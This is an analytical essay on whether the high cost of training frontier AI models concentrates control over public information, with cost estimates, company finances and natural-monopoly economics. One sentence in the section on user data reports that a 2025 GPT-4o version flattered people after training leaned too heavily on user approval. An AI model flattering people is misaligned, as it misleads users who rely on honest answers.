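# Capital Intensity of Frontier AI Training and Control over Information

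## The argument from cost to control

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A single model can write software, summarise a court ruling and answer a question about vaccines. Building one costs more than most organisations can spend, and a handful of companies build most of them. Some writers argue that this cost gives those companies control over what the public reads and believes. In this debate, control over information means the ability to deliberately change the information that many people receive. A company can have many users without having this control. A telephone company, for example, reaches nearly every household but does not control what people say on calls.

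The journalist Jerusalem Demsas made the plainest recent statement of the claim in *Are you there Grok?*, an essay published on 6 May 2026 in the online magazine The Argument. She writes that the internet, smartphones and social media made information cheap to produce, which let far more people produce it. AI, she argues, makes information "extremely expensive" to produce and leaves the job to a few. ChatGPT alone has roughly 900 million weekly users, and only the largest companies and nation-states can afford the hardware behind a frontier model.

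Much of the essay is hopeful. Demsas had expected AI to deepen disagreement over basic facts, but she came to suspect that a few widely used models might give people a common set of facts again. She doesn't assume those facts would be true, and she allows that somebody could train a dominant model to be hostile to liberal democracy. For her, the open question is who gets to control this centralising force.

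Yann LeCun starts from nearly the same picture and sees a danger to democracy. A Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, he is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs. On 23 June 2026 he gave a keynote at United Nations headquarters in New York, during a day on open-source AI that Richardson (2026) summarised in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*. According to the United Nations transcript, he predicted that people will eventually get all of their information through AI assistants. If those assistants belong to a few companies on the US West Coast and in China, he argued, cultural diversity, human rights and democracy are all at risk.

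He had given the reasoning more fully in a 2024 interview, published by the Lex Fridman Podcast as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He argued that no AI system can be unbiased, however well it is engineered, because people disagree about what counts as bias. Democracies dealt with the same problem in newspapers by having a free press with many titles, so he concluded that people need many AI assistants. But a base model, the general model from which developers make finished assistants, is so expensive to train that only a few companies can do it properly. LeCun therefore proposed open base models, which a ministry, a charity or a group of citizens could adapt to its own language and values. He has had a stake in this proposal, since his employer was giving away its Llama models in 2024, and by 2026 he was promoting Project Tapestry, a joint effort to train a shared open model.

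Demsas and LeCun disagree mostly about whether a common source of answers is worth having. Both more or less assume that high cost leads to a common source, and that assumption needs a closer look.

### Training, inference and two kinds of cost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training, the process of building a model. In pre-training, developers process an enormous amount of text, images and audio on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. For text, the model predicts the next fragment, and software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In post-training, according to the report, developers reward some answers and penalise others, often based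 on human ratings. Post-training is one of the points at which a company can shape how its model handles contested questions.

Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Each request takes a little compute (computing capacity), and "reasoning" models use much more because they generate long intermediate working before they answer. The operator is the organisation that runs a model for users and decides its training, instructions and access rules. OpenAI, for instance, operates ChatGPT. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, modify it and become an operator too.

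Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many questions the model answers. Inference is mostly a marginal cost, the cost of producing each further answer. With a fixed cost F, a marginal cost c and q answers, the average cost of an answer is F/q + c. If, to use invented figures, training costs $500 million and each further answer costs a fifth of a cent, the average cost is about 50 cents over a billion answers and a quarter of a cent over a trillion. A developer with a huge audience can therefore charge prices that would bankrupt a developer with a small one, which is a large part of why people expect a high fixed cost to reduce the number of competitors.

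Capital intensity is how much a firm must invest before it can sell the first unit, relative to its sales or its other costs. In *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (2025), Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, compares AI models to railways, which cost a fortune to build and relatively little to run. He adds that the comparison holds only while inference is cheap. But he doesn't expect more expensive inference to help small firms, because the race to offer faster answers and longer inputs also rewards scale.

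Demsas's sentence is ambiguous. AI has made it expensive to build the thing that produces information, but it has also made each further page very cheap, since anybody with a chatbot can have an essay in seconds. Demsas partly acknowledges this in her footnotes. She concedes that people can use the same few models for opposite ends, though varied output is compatible with centralised production. The body of the essay refers to the hardware needed to *run* a frontier model, but in a footnote she grants that running costs are falling fast and that older models now fit on a single workstation, and adds that training is a different question. Her claim is most defensible as one about fixed cost.

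### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Frontier models cost more than most organisations can raise.
2. High cost leaves few producers.
3. People come to rely on those producers' models for information.
4. Whoever operates a model can change the answers that its users receive.

The conclusion is that a few organisations have control over information, and that they have it because frontier models are expensive.

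The parts of this argument come from different sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI monopolies*, from Economic Policy, treats the computing power needed for training as a major barrier to entry that only the best-resourced technology companies can overcome. LeCun told his UN audience that people with a question already ask an assistant and skip the primary source. An earlier post, Stanley (2025), *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, describes the operator's power most clearly. Stanley writes that operators could filter what people learn by choosing which of a model's biases to correct, or by building in new ones too subtle for outsiders to detect.

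The argument predates AI. In October 1945, Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He considered tanks tyrannical and muskets democratic. Stanley had this passage in mind when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and he thought language models looked a lot like tanks. By August 2025 he found the matter much less clear, because more organisations could build models and useful ones had begun to run on local machines.

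The argument about AI needs more premises than Orwell's rule does. A tank can be used against people who want nothing to do with it, so once a few states own all the tanks, little more needs proving. A chatbot influences only people who consult it or hear from someone who did, and its owner gains control only if the owner can steer the answers. The argument therefore needs separate premises that people rely on chatbots and that owners can steer what they say.

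The conclusion depends on all four premises. If training were cheap, a university or a regional newspaper could build its own frontier model. A few companies might still dominate through habit or deals with phone makers, but cost would not be the cause of their dominance, and policies aimed at cost would not address it. If training stayed expensive, many governments and rich firms might still pay for it, or one developer might pay and then publish the weights. Even a small number of producers would not necessarily control information. The world has very few large particle colliders, and nobody worries that their owners control public opinion. AI developers' customers might likewise use the models to write code and get their news elsewhere.

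The remaining case, in which everybody relies on a few models that their operators cannot steer, is more plausible than it sounds, and Demsas partly believes it. She holds that the books, newspapers and journals in the training data push models towards mainstream liberal views. She also holds that attempts to move a model away from those views have mostly failed, although a sustained effort costing a few hundred million dollars might succeed. If she is right about the influence of the training data, her reason for expecting uniform answers is also a reason to doubt that anyone can control them.

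The argument also depends on two unstated conditions. First, people must rely on the expensive models. If a cheap, two-year-old model answers most everyday questions well enough, the cost of training frontier models has little bearing on who informs the public. Second, because each operator can change only the answers its own users receive, control over the public as a whole requires that one operator has most of the audience or that several lean the same way.

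The four premises in this argument are less likely to all be true than any one of them is on its own. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

### Builders, audiences and answers

People who call AI "centralising" may mean that few companies build the models, that few companies reach the audience, or that the answers are all alike. Media policy has long made similar distinctions. Napoli (1999), in *Deconstructing the diversity principle*, divided media diversity into source, content and exposure. Source diversity concerns producers and outlets, as Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj (2023) explain in *Platforms and Exposure Diversity*. Content diversity concerns the views, origin and language of the material, and exposure diversity concerns the range that audiences actually meet and engage with.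 Exposure diversity fits the AI case only loosely, because it describes what a person reads, while audience concentration describes a company's reach. But *Platforms and Exposure Diversity* also warns that having many sources does not by itself secure varied output, and that warning applies directly to AI.

If ten rival companies each had their own model and a tenth of the users, but all the models gave the same answer, content would be concentrated even though production and audience were not. Something close to this happens in experiments. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river.

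Schaeffer and colleagues ran the test to dispute an earlier paper by Jiang and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which put open-ended questions to 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came, on average, from about eight different models. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that answers about time bunch together. They object that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that the earlier paper never measured how varied people's answers would be. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) does include people, and most pairs of models in it were more alike than the human baseline. Switching to another model still brought more variety than asking the same one again. Metaphors are very different from news, but the experiments establish that rivals' models can converge, as they did on the river as a metaphor for time, without anyone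 having arranged or controlled it.

Production can also be concentrated on its own. This happens when one company trains a base model and publishes the weights, and hundreds of organisations adapt it for their own audiences. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave the example of a project, with money from a founder of the Indian company Infosys, to make Llama 2 work in all 22 of India's official languages. He hopes for this arrangement, but the warning about sources applies to it because assistants that share a base model may share many of its tendencies.

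An audience can be concentrated even when there are many developers and their models give different answers. This would happen if a single popular app passed each question to one of fifty developers' models, chosen for their variety. The app's owner could change the selection at any time and would have more control over information than any of the fifty developers.

### The comparative claim

People who make this argument often make a separate claim that AI concentrates control more than other costly goods do, or more than social media does. Demsas calls AI "the anti-social media". *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who says that social media moved power from experts to the masses and that language models are a "technocratising force" moving it back. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising"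 to an essay that Williams published on 3 March 2026.

This claim could be false even if all four premises are true. Newspapers and television also required heavy investment, and their owners could also decide what was published or broadcast. Aircraft are expensive to develop and have few makers, but they don't convey opinions, so the comparison is only useful for testing whether high costs leave few producers. Posting on social media costs almost nothing, but this has not dispersed control. Most users see posts through an algorithmic feed, in which a platform's software selects and orders other people's posts, and the platform's owner can change the ordering.

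Williams's thesis is about whose opinions become more widely accepted. A company whose model faithfully relays the consensus of epidemiologists increases the epidemiologists' influence and exercises very little control of its own. Showing that AI concentrates control more than a newspaper or a feed does would require comparing how far a single owner can shift what people learn, how many people the shift reaches, and how likely they are to notice it.

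## What a frontier model costs to build

The first premise is that frontier models cost more than most organisations can raise. This is hard to check because a model's cost depends on what is counted. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, one team of researchers gave two reasonable estimates in the same paper. The $40 million estimate covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during training, while the $800 million estimate is what the hardware cost to buy.

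### Ways of pricing a training run

Both figures come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. They looked mainly at the final training run, which produces the released model. A developer buys chips, servers and networking equipment, trains a model on them for a few months and then uses them for something else. The team's preferred method therefore amortises the hardware, charging each model only for the value the hardware lost during the run instead of the full purchase price.

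Chips lose value mostly because newer chips do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assumed a rate that leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after one year. Their formula amounts to this:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs, and there are 8,760 hours in a year. The 0.32 approximates the share of its value that a chip loses in a year. It is a straight-line approximation, so it is slightly higher than the 28% that a chip loses over a full year at the assumed rate. A cluster that trains a model for three months therefore loses about 8% of its starting value, and the cost of training the model is that loss plus the cost of energy.

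GPT-4's estimated amortised cost is $40 million, a twentieth of the hardware's purchase price. Across the models in the paper, the hardware usually cost ten to a hundred times as much to buy as it lost in value during training. The amortised cost is the better guide to whether a model will pay for itself over the years, but the purchase price is closer to what a newcomer without chips would have to spend, unless it can rent them.

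The second method multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly rental price that cloud companies charge. It's much simpler, because the rental price already includes electricity and networking. Its estimates average about twice those of the first method, so if GPT-4 were typical, its final run would come to around $80 million. Cottier and colleagues consider these figures too high for most frontier models, since the big developers own their chips or have private deals with cloud companies. The higher figure may be realistic for an outsider paying list prices.

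The third method covers the whole development programme, including experiments, failed attempts and salaries. It takes far more work, and the team applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They estimated that development as a whole used between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run. For GPT-4 that would mean roughly $48 million to $160 million for hardware and energy alone. Pay for research staff, including equity, made up between 29% and 49% of the total cost of each model. The staff figures are rough because the team worked from lists of contributors and public salary data, and for most of the models assumed that a typical contributor had spent about a fifth of their time on the project.

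The methods give different cost levels but similar growth rates. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary of the work, covers 45 models, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out. The amortised cost of a final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Estimates based on rental prices gave a factor of 2.6. If amortised costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

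That forecast implies a cost of about $740 million in July 2026, starting from $40 million in March 2023 and multiplying by 2.4 each year. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses the same kind of amortised estimate to chart the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to that month, and finds that the cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That would be about $400 million, or growth by a factor of 2.0 a year, which is at the bottom of the forecast's original interval.

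The database has cost estimates for only some models, so it may be missing a more expensive run, and costs may have stayed closer to the old trend than the chart suggests. Some predictions were still clearly higher than the published estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024. More than two years later, the highest estimate in Poleg's chart was still in the hundreds of millions.

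Almost no university, newspaper or charity can afford to spend several hundred million dollars on a model, but a medium-sized government or a large bank could. If the final training run were the only expense, building a frontier model would be too expensive for most organisations, with many exceptions.

### From operations to dollars

Outsiders rarely know how many chips a developer used or for how long. They can often estimate how many arithmetic operations the training required, and then convert the operations into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI newsletter, give the formula:

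cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak operations per second is the chip's speed when it never has to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

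Suppose a training run takes 10²⁵ operations, an invented but realistic number. At full speed one chip performs about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. At 25% utilisation it manages 8.9 × 10¹⁷, so the run needs about 11.2 million chip-hours, and at $2.25 each those cost about $25 million. The answer moves a lot within the stated ranges:

| Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
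|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $1.50 | 8.0 million | $12 million |
| 25% | $2.25 | 11.2 million | $25 million |
| 15% | $3.00 | 18.7 million | $56 million |

The highest cost is almost five times the lowest, even though the number of operations is the same in every row. The top and bottom rows are unlikely combinations, because each requires two assumptions to be near the ends of their ranges at once. Values outside the ranges are also possible, because Denain and Wu treat the ends as 10th and 90th percentiles in their calculations.

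Post-training makes it harder to convert a count of operations into a cost. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, requires the model to generate many answers, which keeps the chips much less busy than pre-training does. At 5% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour, the same 10²⁵ operations would cost about $126 million instead of $25 million. The right utilisation figure is unclear, since the newsletter's main text gives a range of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and its appendix gives 1% to 10%. As a developer puts more compute into this stage, the operation count alone becomes a less reliable guide to cost.

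### What developers spend before the final run

Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas in small models, repeats the promising ones at larger sizes, generates artificial training data and trains some models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The estimate covered only one company in one year, so it was unclear whether that split was typical.

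In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. This let Denain and Wu compare that spending with their own estimates of the compute cost of the models each company had released. For each model, they took the number of operations, estimating it where the company hadn't published enough detail, and converted it to dollars with the formula above. Because a company pays for research some months before a model appears, they matched each spending period with the models released a quarter later.

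| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

To see how far the unknowns could move these shares, they ran the calculation 50,000 times, drawing new values for utilisation, chip price and any undisclosed operation counts each time. MiniMax's share was the least certain. Much of it depends on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is probably too low, because it removes the cost of training the Hailuo models but leaves the research on them in the total.

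Z.ai's share is more likely to be too high, because the company disclosed only what it paid outside suppliers for research compute, which excludes the hardware it owns. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. The basic finding would hold even if every share in the table were twice as large, because final runs would still take less than half of the research compute budget at all three companies.

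These results also imply more development compute than the older estimate of 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. A share of 9.6% implies a multiple of about ten, and even MiniMax's 22.6% implies more than four. Part of the gap arises because Cottier and colleagues estimated the experiments behind one particular model, whereas the newer figures cover everything a company's researchers did in a year, including work that never led to a product. The older estimate also relied on evidence about models such as GPT-3, from a time when developers had much less money for experiments.

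The price of a final training run is roughly what a model would cost a developer who already knew how to build it. A frontier developer also has to pay for ideas that fail, some of which a follower can skip. In 2024, final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

But the full $5 billion may overstate what staying at the frontier required. It's what OpenAI chose to spend, and it includes basic research that a more frugal competitor might have skipped. The necessary amount was between $500 million and $5 billion, before salaries. Quite a few governments and companies could have paid $500 million, but far fewer could have paid $5 billion and then a larger bill the next year.

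### Spending in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has disclosed how much power its computing capacity draws, so its growth is easier to track than its rivals'. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the figure at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. For comparison, Cottier and colleagues estimated that training Gemini Ultra required 0.035 gigawatts.

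Computing capacity grew faster than power because newer chips do more with each watt. Researchers measure the combined capacity of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A developer with one million could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its capacity for research and training and the other half to run inference for around a billion users.

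OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. Its leaked accounts for that year roughly fit this. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion, and close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. If half of the $17 billion went to research and OpenAI still put a tenth of that into final training runs, then all the models it released would have cost somewhat over $800 million to train. This estimate extrapolates from the 2024 share, but it suggests that final training runs may be a small part of the company's spending.

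Anthropic's figures come from the documents it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This sum covers compute for both customers and research, so it isn't a measure of training cost. It was more than half of the company's revenue for the quarter, which Nolan (2026) puts at $17 billion in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

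Very little of this was investment in the accounting sense. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026 because it rents nearly all of its compute, as Tully (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. That was about 3% of its revenue, so by that measure one of the leading developers of frontier models was hardly capital-intensive.

The companies that own the data centres record the investment in their accounts. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also develops AI models and owns data centres. It invested $15.8 billion in AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026). In the third quarter, its AI business invested $16.4 billion, more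 than twice its revenue of $7.6 billion, as EconoTimes reported in *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

Those sums don't show what SpaceX's own models cost to build either, because the company rents some of its capacity to competitors, including Anthropic. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

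A developer that rents compute avoids the purchase price but still can't cut the expense at will. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The payments run for up to two decades. When the total was $630 billion, Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel contracts making up 70% of that value, so it would owe the money whether or not it used the chips.

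A company that avoids such promises pays more for compute. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year agreements. A developer that can credibly sign a long contract therefore gets a lower price per chip-hour in the formula above. Anthropic now also plans to equip some data centres of its own, which will move more of the spending back into its own accounts.

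In October 2026, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Tully wrote the next day that the sale was expected to raise another $100 billion, but this was only a forecast because Anthropic had left the price and number of shares blank. That amount would cover only about two and a half years of compute at the third-quarter rate, or 11% of the company's commitments.

Yet Anthropic had used surprisingly little of its investors' money by then. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it had raised $141 billion before the share sale and still held $131 billion. On those numbers, it reached the frontier with about $10 billion of outside money, and its customers paid for most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate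 limit on the growth of frontier compute.

Ten billion dollars is still out of reach for most organisations, so the first premise holds, but it is far less than headline commitments suggest. A newcomer might need more. Anthropic already had a product to sell when its compute bill was in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and its revenue grew with the bill. A company starting from nothing in late 2026 would have to find customers for a model that competes with Anthropic's, or persuade investors to cover a much larger gap between revenue and costs until it did.

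## Whether high costs leave few producers

An organisation that can raise ten billion dollars will spend it on a frontier model only if it expects to earn the money back. The number of producers therefore depends on both the cost of entry and how much customers will pay once several firms are competing for them. In the extreme case, called a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market at a lower cost than several could.

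### When one firm is cheaper than two

Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q. A market is a natural monopoly if dividing the output between two firms, which make Q1 and Q2, always costs more than leaving it with one:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

A cost function is subadditive when one firm can produce the whole output at a lower cost than several firms could. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a factory big enough to make all the ping-pong balls in the world. If somebody built a second one, competition would push the price down to the marginal cost of a ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of their factory. So nobody has much reason to build the second one.

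A high fixed cost isn't enough to create a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than two. Suppose each further unit costs more than the last because the factory is running out of room, so that producing Q units costs C(Q) = F + cQ + dQ², where F is the fixed cost. Two firms that split the output equally pay 2F + cQ + dQ²/2 in total. The single firm is cheaper only if F is greater than dQ²/2, so in a large enough market two firms cost less. Goldstein and Salib mention airlines and power plants as industries that looked like natural monopolies in theory but turned out not to be.

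A trained model has no fixed capacity like a factory's, because its operator can copy it onto as many chips as it can get. Chips do run short, which is why Anthropic paid extra for compute at short notice in 2026. But if the cost of an answer is roughly constant, d is zero and one firm is always cheaper than two by the fixed cost, F. This would be true even if F were ten dollars, so every mobile game would count as a natural monopoly by this test. The inequality therefore doesn't show how many firms will survive, which depends on how F compares with the cost of serving customers and with the revenue they bring in.

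### The case for concentration

Tejas Narechania, a legal scholar, made an early version of the case in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). In the passages that Goldstein and Salib quote, he reasons that the average cost of a query keeps falling as the number of queries grows. He also expects the first application on the market to collect data from real customers before any competitor can, and to improve by training on that data. He concedes that ordinary software costs little to develop compared with a power plant and an electric grid, so competition in software wastes less than competition between utilities would.

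*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) makes a fuller economic case by adding economies of scope to economies of scale. The same model can edit an article, plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice, so a company that has paid for pre-training can enter each of these markets for little more than the cost of adapting the model. A specialist that trained its own model for one market would have to recover the whole cost from that market.

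Some inputs are also scarce. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a newcomer with less has to pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders. New companies can't collect text as freely as earlier developers could. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that gather web pages for training.

Korinek and Vipra feared that the market would tip, as markets for online platforms had. Many firms enter such a market and lose money for years, until only one or a few remain and can raise their prices. Early signs of this appeared in 2024. Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and gave the company a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspected that these start-ups had realised how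 quickly the necessary investment was growing.

Yet the market they described was fiercely competitive. In September 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, but a year later 14 companies had models that beat its original version. On a site where people compare two answers and pick the better one, the top-ranked model was expected to beat the fifth-ranked only 57% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This evidence doesn't clearly support either side, because a price war can be a sign of healthy competition or the prelude to a shake-out.

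### Fixed costs that grow with the market

As frontier models become more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra point out that the market is growing too, and they couldn't tell whether it would grow faster than costs. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why a growing market may never make room for more firms. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. In some industries, such as salt refining, technology more or less fixes this cost. In others, firms choose how much to spend, because more advertising or research makes their product more attractive. When a market of this second kind grows, winning customers is worth more, so firms spend more to win them and the cost of entry rises.

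A textbook model shows the effect. Suppose customers spend S in total and n identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Each firm then earns S/n² before it pays its fixed cost F. Firms keep entering until S/n² equals F, so

n = √(S/F)

If S is $9 billion and F is $1 billion, the market has room for three firms. If S grows to $36 billion and F stays the same, it has room for six. But if competition over quality has also pushed F up to $4 billion, it still has room for three. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries across six countries. Where firms advertised little, large markets could be quite fragmented, but where they advertised heavily, concentration stayed high even in the largest markets.

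Frontier AI is more like Sutton's heavily advertised foods than like salt, since each developer decides how much research to do and does it to get ahead of the others. The growth rates also seem to fit this comparison, though the figures are rough. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, and OpenAI alone had revenue of $13 billion in 2025. At the rates in the previous section, the cost of a frontier training run grows four- to sixfold over two years. Demand grew faster than cost if other companies' sales are counted, but probably not by enough to support many developers.

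Sutton's mechanism works only if customers move to the better product. If many are content with a cheaper one, the biggest spenders can't take the whole market. Some business customers seem content with cheaper models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a software executive who saw use of open-weight models surge because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer told the same outlet that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks at up to a fiftieth of the cost. Both men work in software, and people may want different things from a coding tool than they want when they ask about the news. Still, rising research budgets seem to limit the number of leaders more than the number of usable models.

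### One firm or two, in dollars

Goldstein and Salib respond to the natural monopoly argument by saying that the fixed cost of training is small compared with demand. They suppose that a model like GPT-5 costs about $1 billion to train, serving ChatGPT's users costs about $5 billion, and revenue is over $10 billion. They offer these figures as rough guesses, and the serving cost appears to come from a report about 2024, while the revenue is for 2025.

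With these numbers, one firm could supply the market for $6 billion. Two firms splitting the customers equally would each pay $1 billion for training and $2.5 billion for serving, or $7 billion together. The costs are subadditive, as they always are when the marginal cost is constant, but the second firm adds only 17% to the total. If revenue stayed at $10 billion, two firms would have $3 billion left over, and five could break even.

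Revenue would probably fall below $10 billion, because rivals cut prices. A 30% cut with no increase in use would reduce revenue to $7 billion and eliminate the two firms' surplus. A single firm would still have $1 billion left at that price. The market therefore has room for two firms only if competition is milder than the price war Korinek and Vipra described, or if lower prices bring in many more customers.

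The number of producers the market can support depends heavily on what the fixed cost includes. A company that trained one model and then stopped would soon have nothing worth selling, so the cost of staying in the market includes research for the next model. OpenAI reportedly spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, split about evenly between research and inference. Research compute doesn't rise with the number of answers sold, so the roughly $8 billion spent on it can count as fixed.

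| Fixed cost per firm | Cost of serving everyone | One firm | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (training one model) | $5 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | $9 billion |
| $8 billion (all research compute) | $8 billion | $16 billion | $24 billion | $40 billion |

If fixed costs (F) include research, a second firm adds 50% to the total cost instead of 17%. OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion wouldn't cover one firm's compute, and two firms sharing that revenue would together lose $11 billion. Whether the industry looks competitive or close to a natural monopoly therefore depends on whether F includes research. Neither calculation includes salaries.

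The wider definition is too harsh in some respects, because research in 2025 was partly for models that customers would pay for in 2026, and revenue was growing fast. Goldstein and Salib likewise attribute the losses to investment in research and growth, not to failed products. Anthropic's accounts support this explanation. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue more than covered its compute bill, including compute for research, although other costs left it with an operating loss. OpenAI was in the market at the same time, so there is evidently room for at least two companies with research budgets in the billions.

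A second firm may also be able to skip much of the research. If it has to repeat all $8 billion of the first firm's research, the two firms spend $24 billion in total. If it has to repeat only a tenth, they spend $16.8 billion, 5% more than one firm would spend alone. The result depends more on how much research a later developer can skip than on the price of a training run.

### User data

One worry is that the most popular product collects the most user data, improves fastest and becomes more popular still. Goldstein and Salib think that reinforcement learning has weakened this loop. Developers now reward a model for solving problems whose answers software can check, such as math questions. Progress then depends on good problems and well-built simulated environments, and customers' conversations contribute little. More user data can even do harm. In 2025, OpenAI relied too heavily on users'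 approval and produced a version of GPT-4o that flattered people.

Korinek and Vipra doubted that user data was the main source of better models. They also cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from users can favour the firm that is behind if each new batch of data is worth much less than the last. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models may pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users, which a developer without a popular product can't do.

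Even if users' data never matters much, developers must still cover the fixed costs of paying engineers to build reinforcement learning environments and buying the compute to train models in them. Reinforcement learning may have reduced the advantage of having many users while increasing the advantage of having a large budget.

### Why a later developer pays less

Goldstein and Salib count roughly four companies at the frontier and don't claim that many will lead. They think that number may be close to ideal, because the leaders earn enough to pay for innovation and others soon compete the profits away. Their essay argues against monopoly, but the argument that high costs lead to control over information requires only that there be few producers. Their claim about followers, the developers that reach a given capability later and at lower cost, is the part relevant to that argument.

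Part of the claim rests on scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the compute used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

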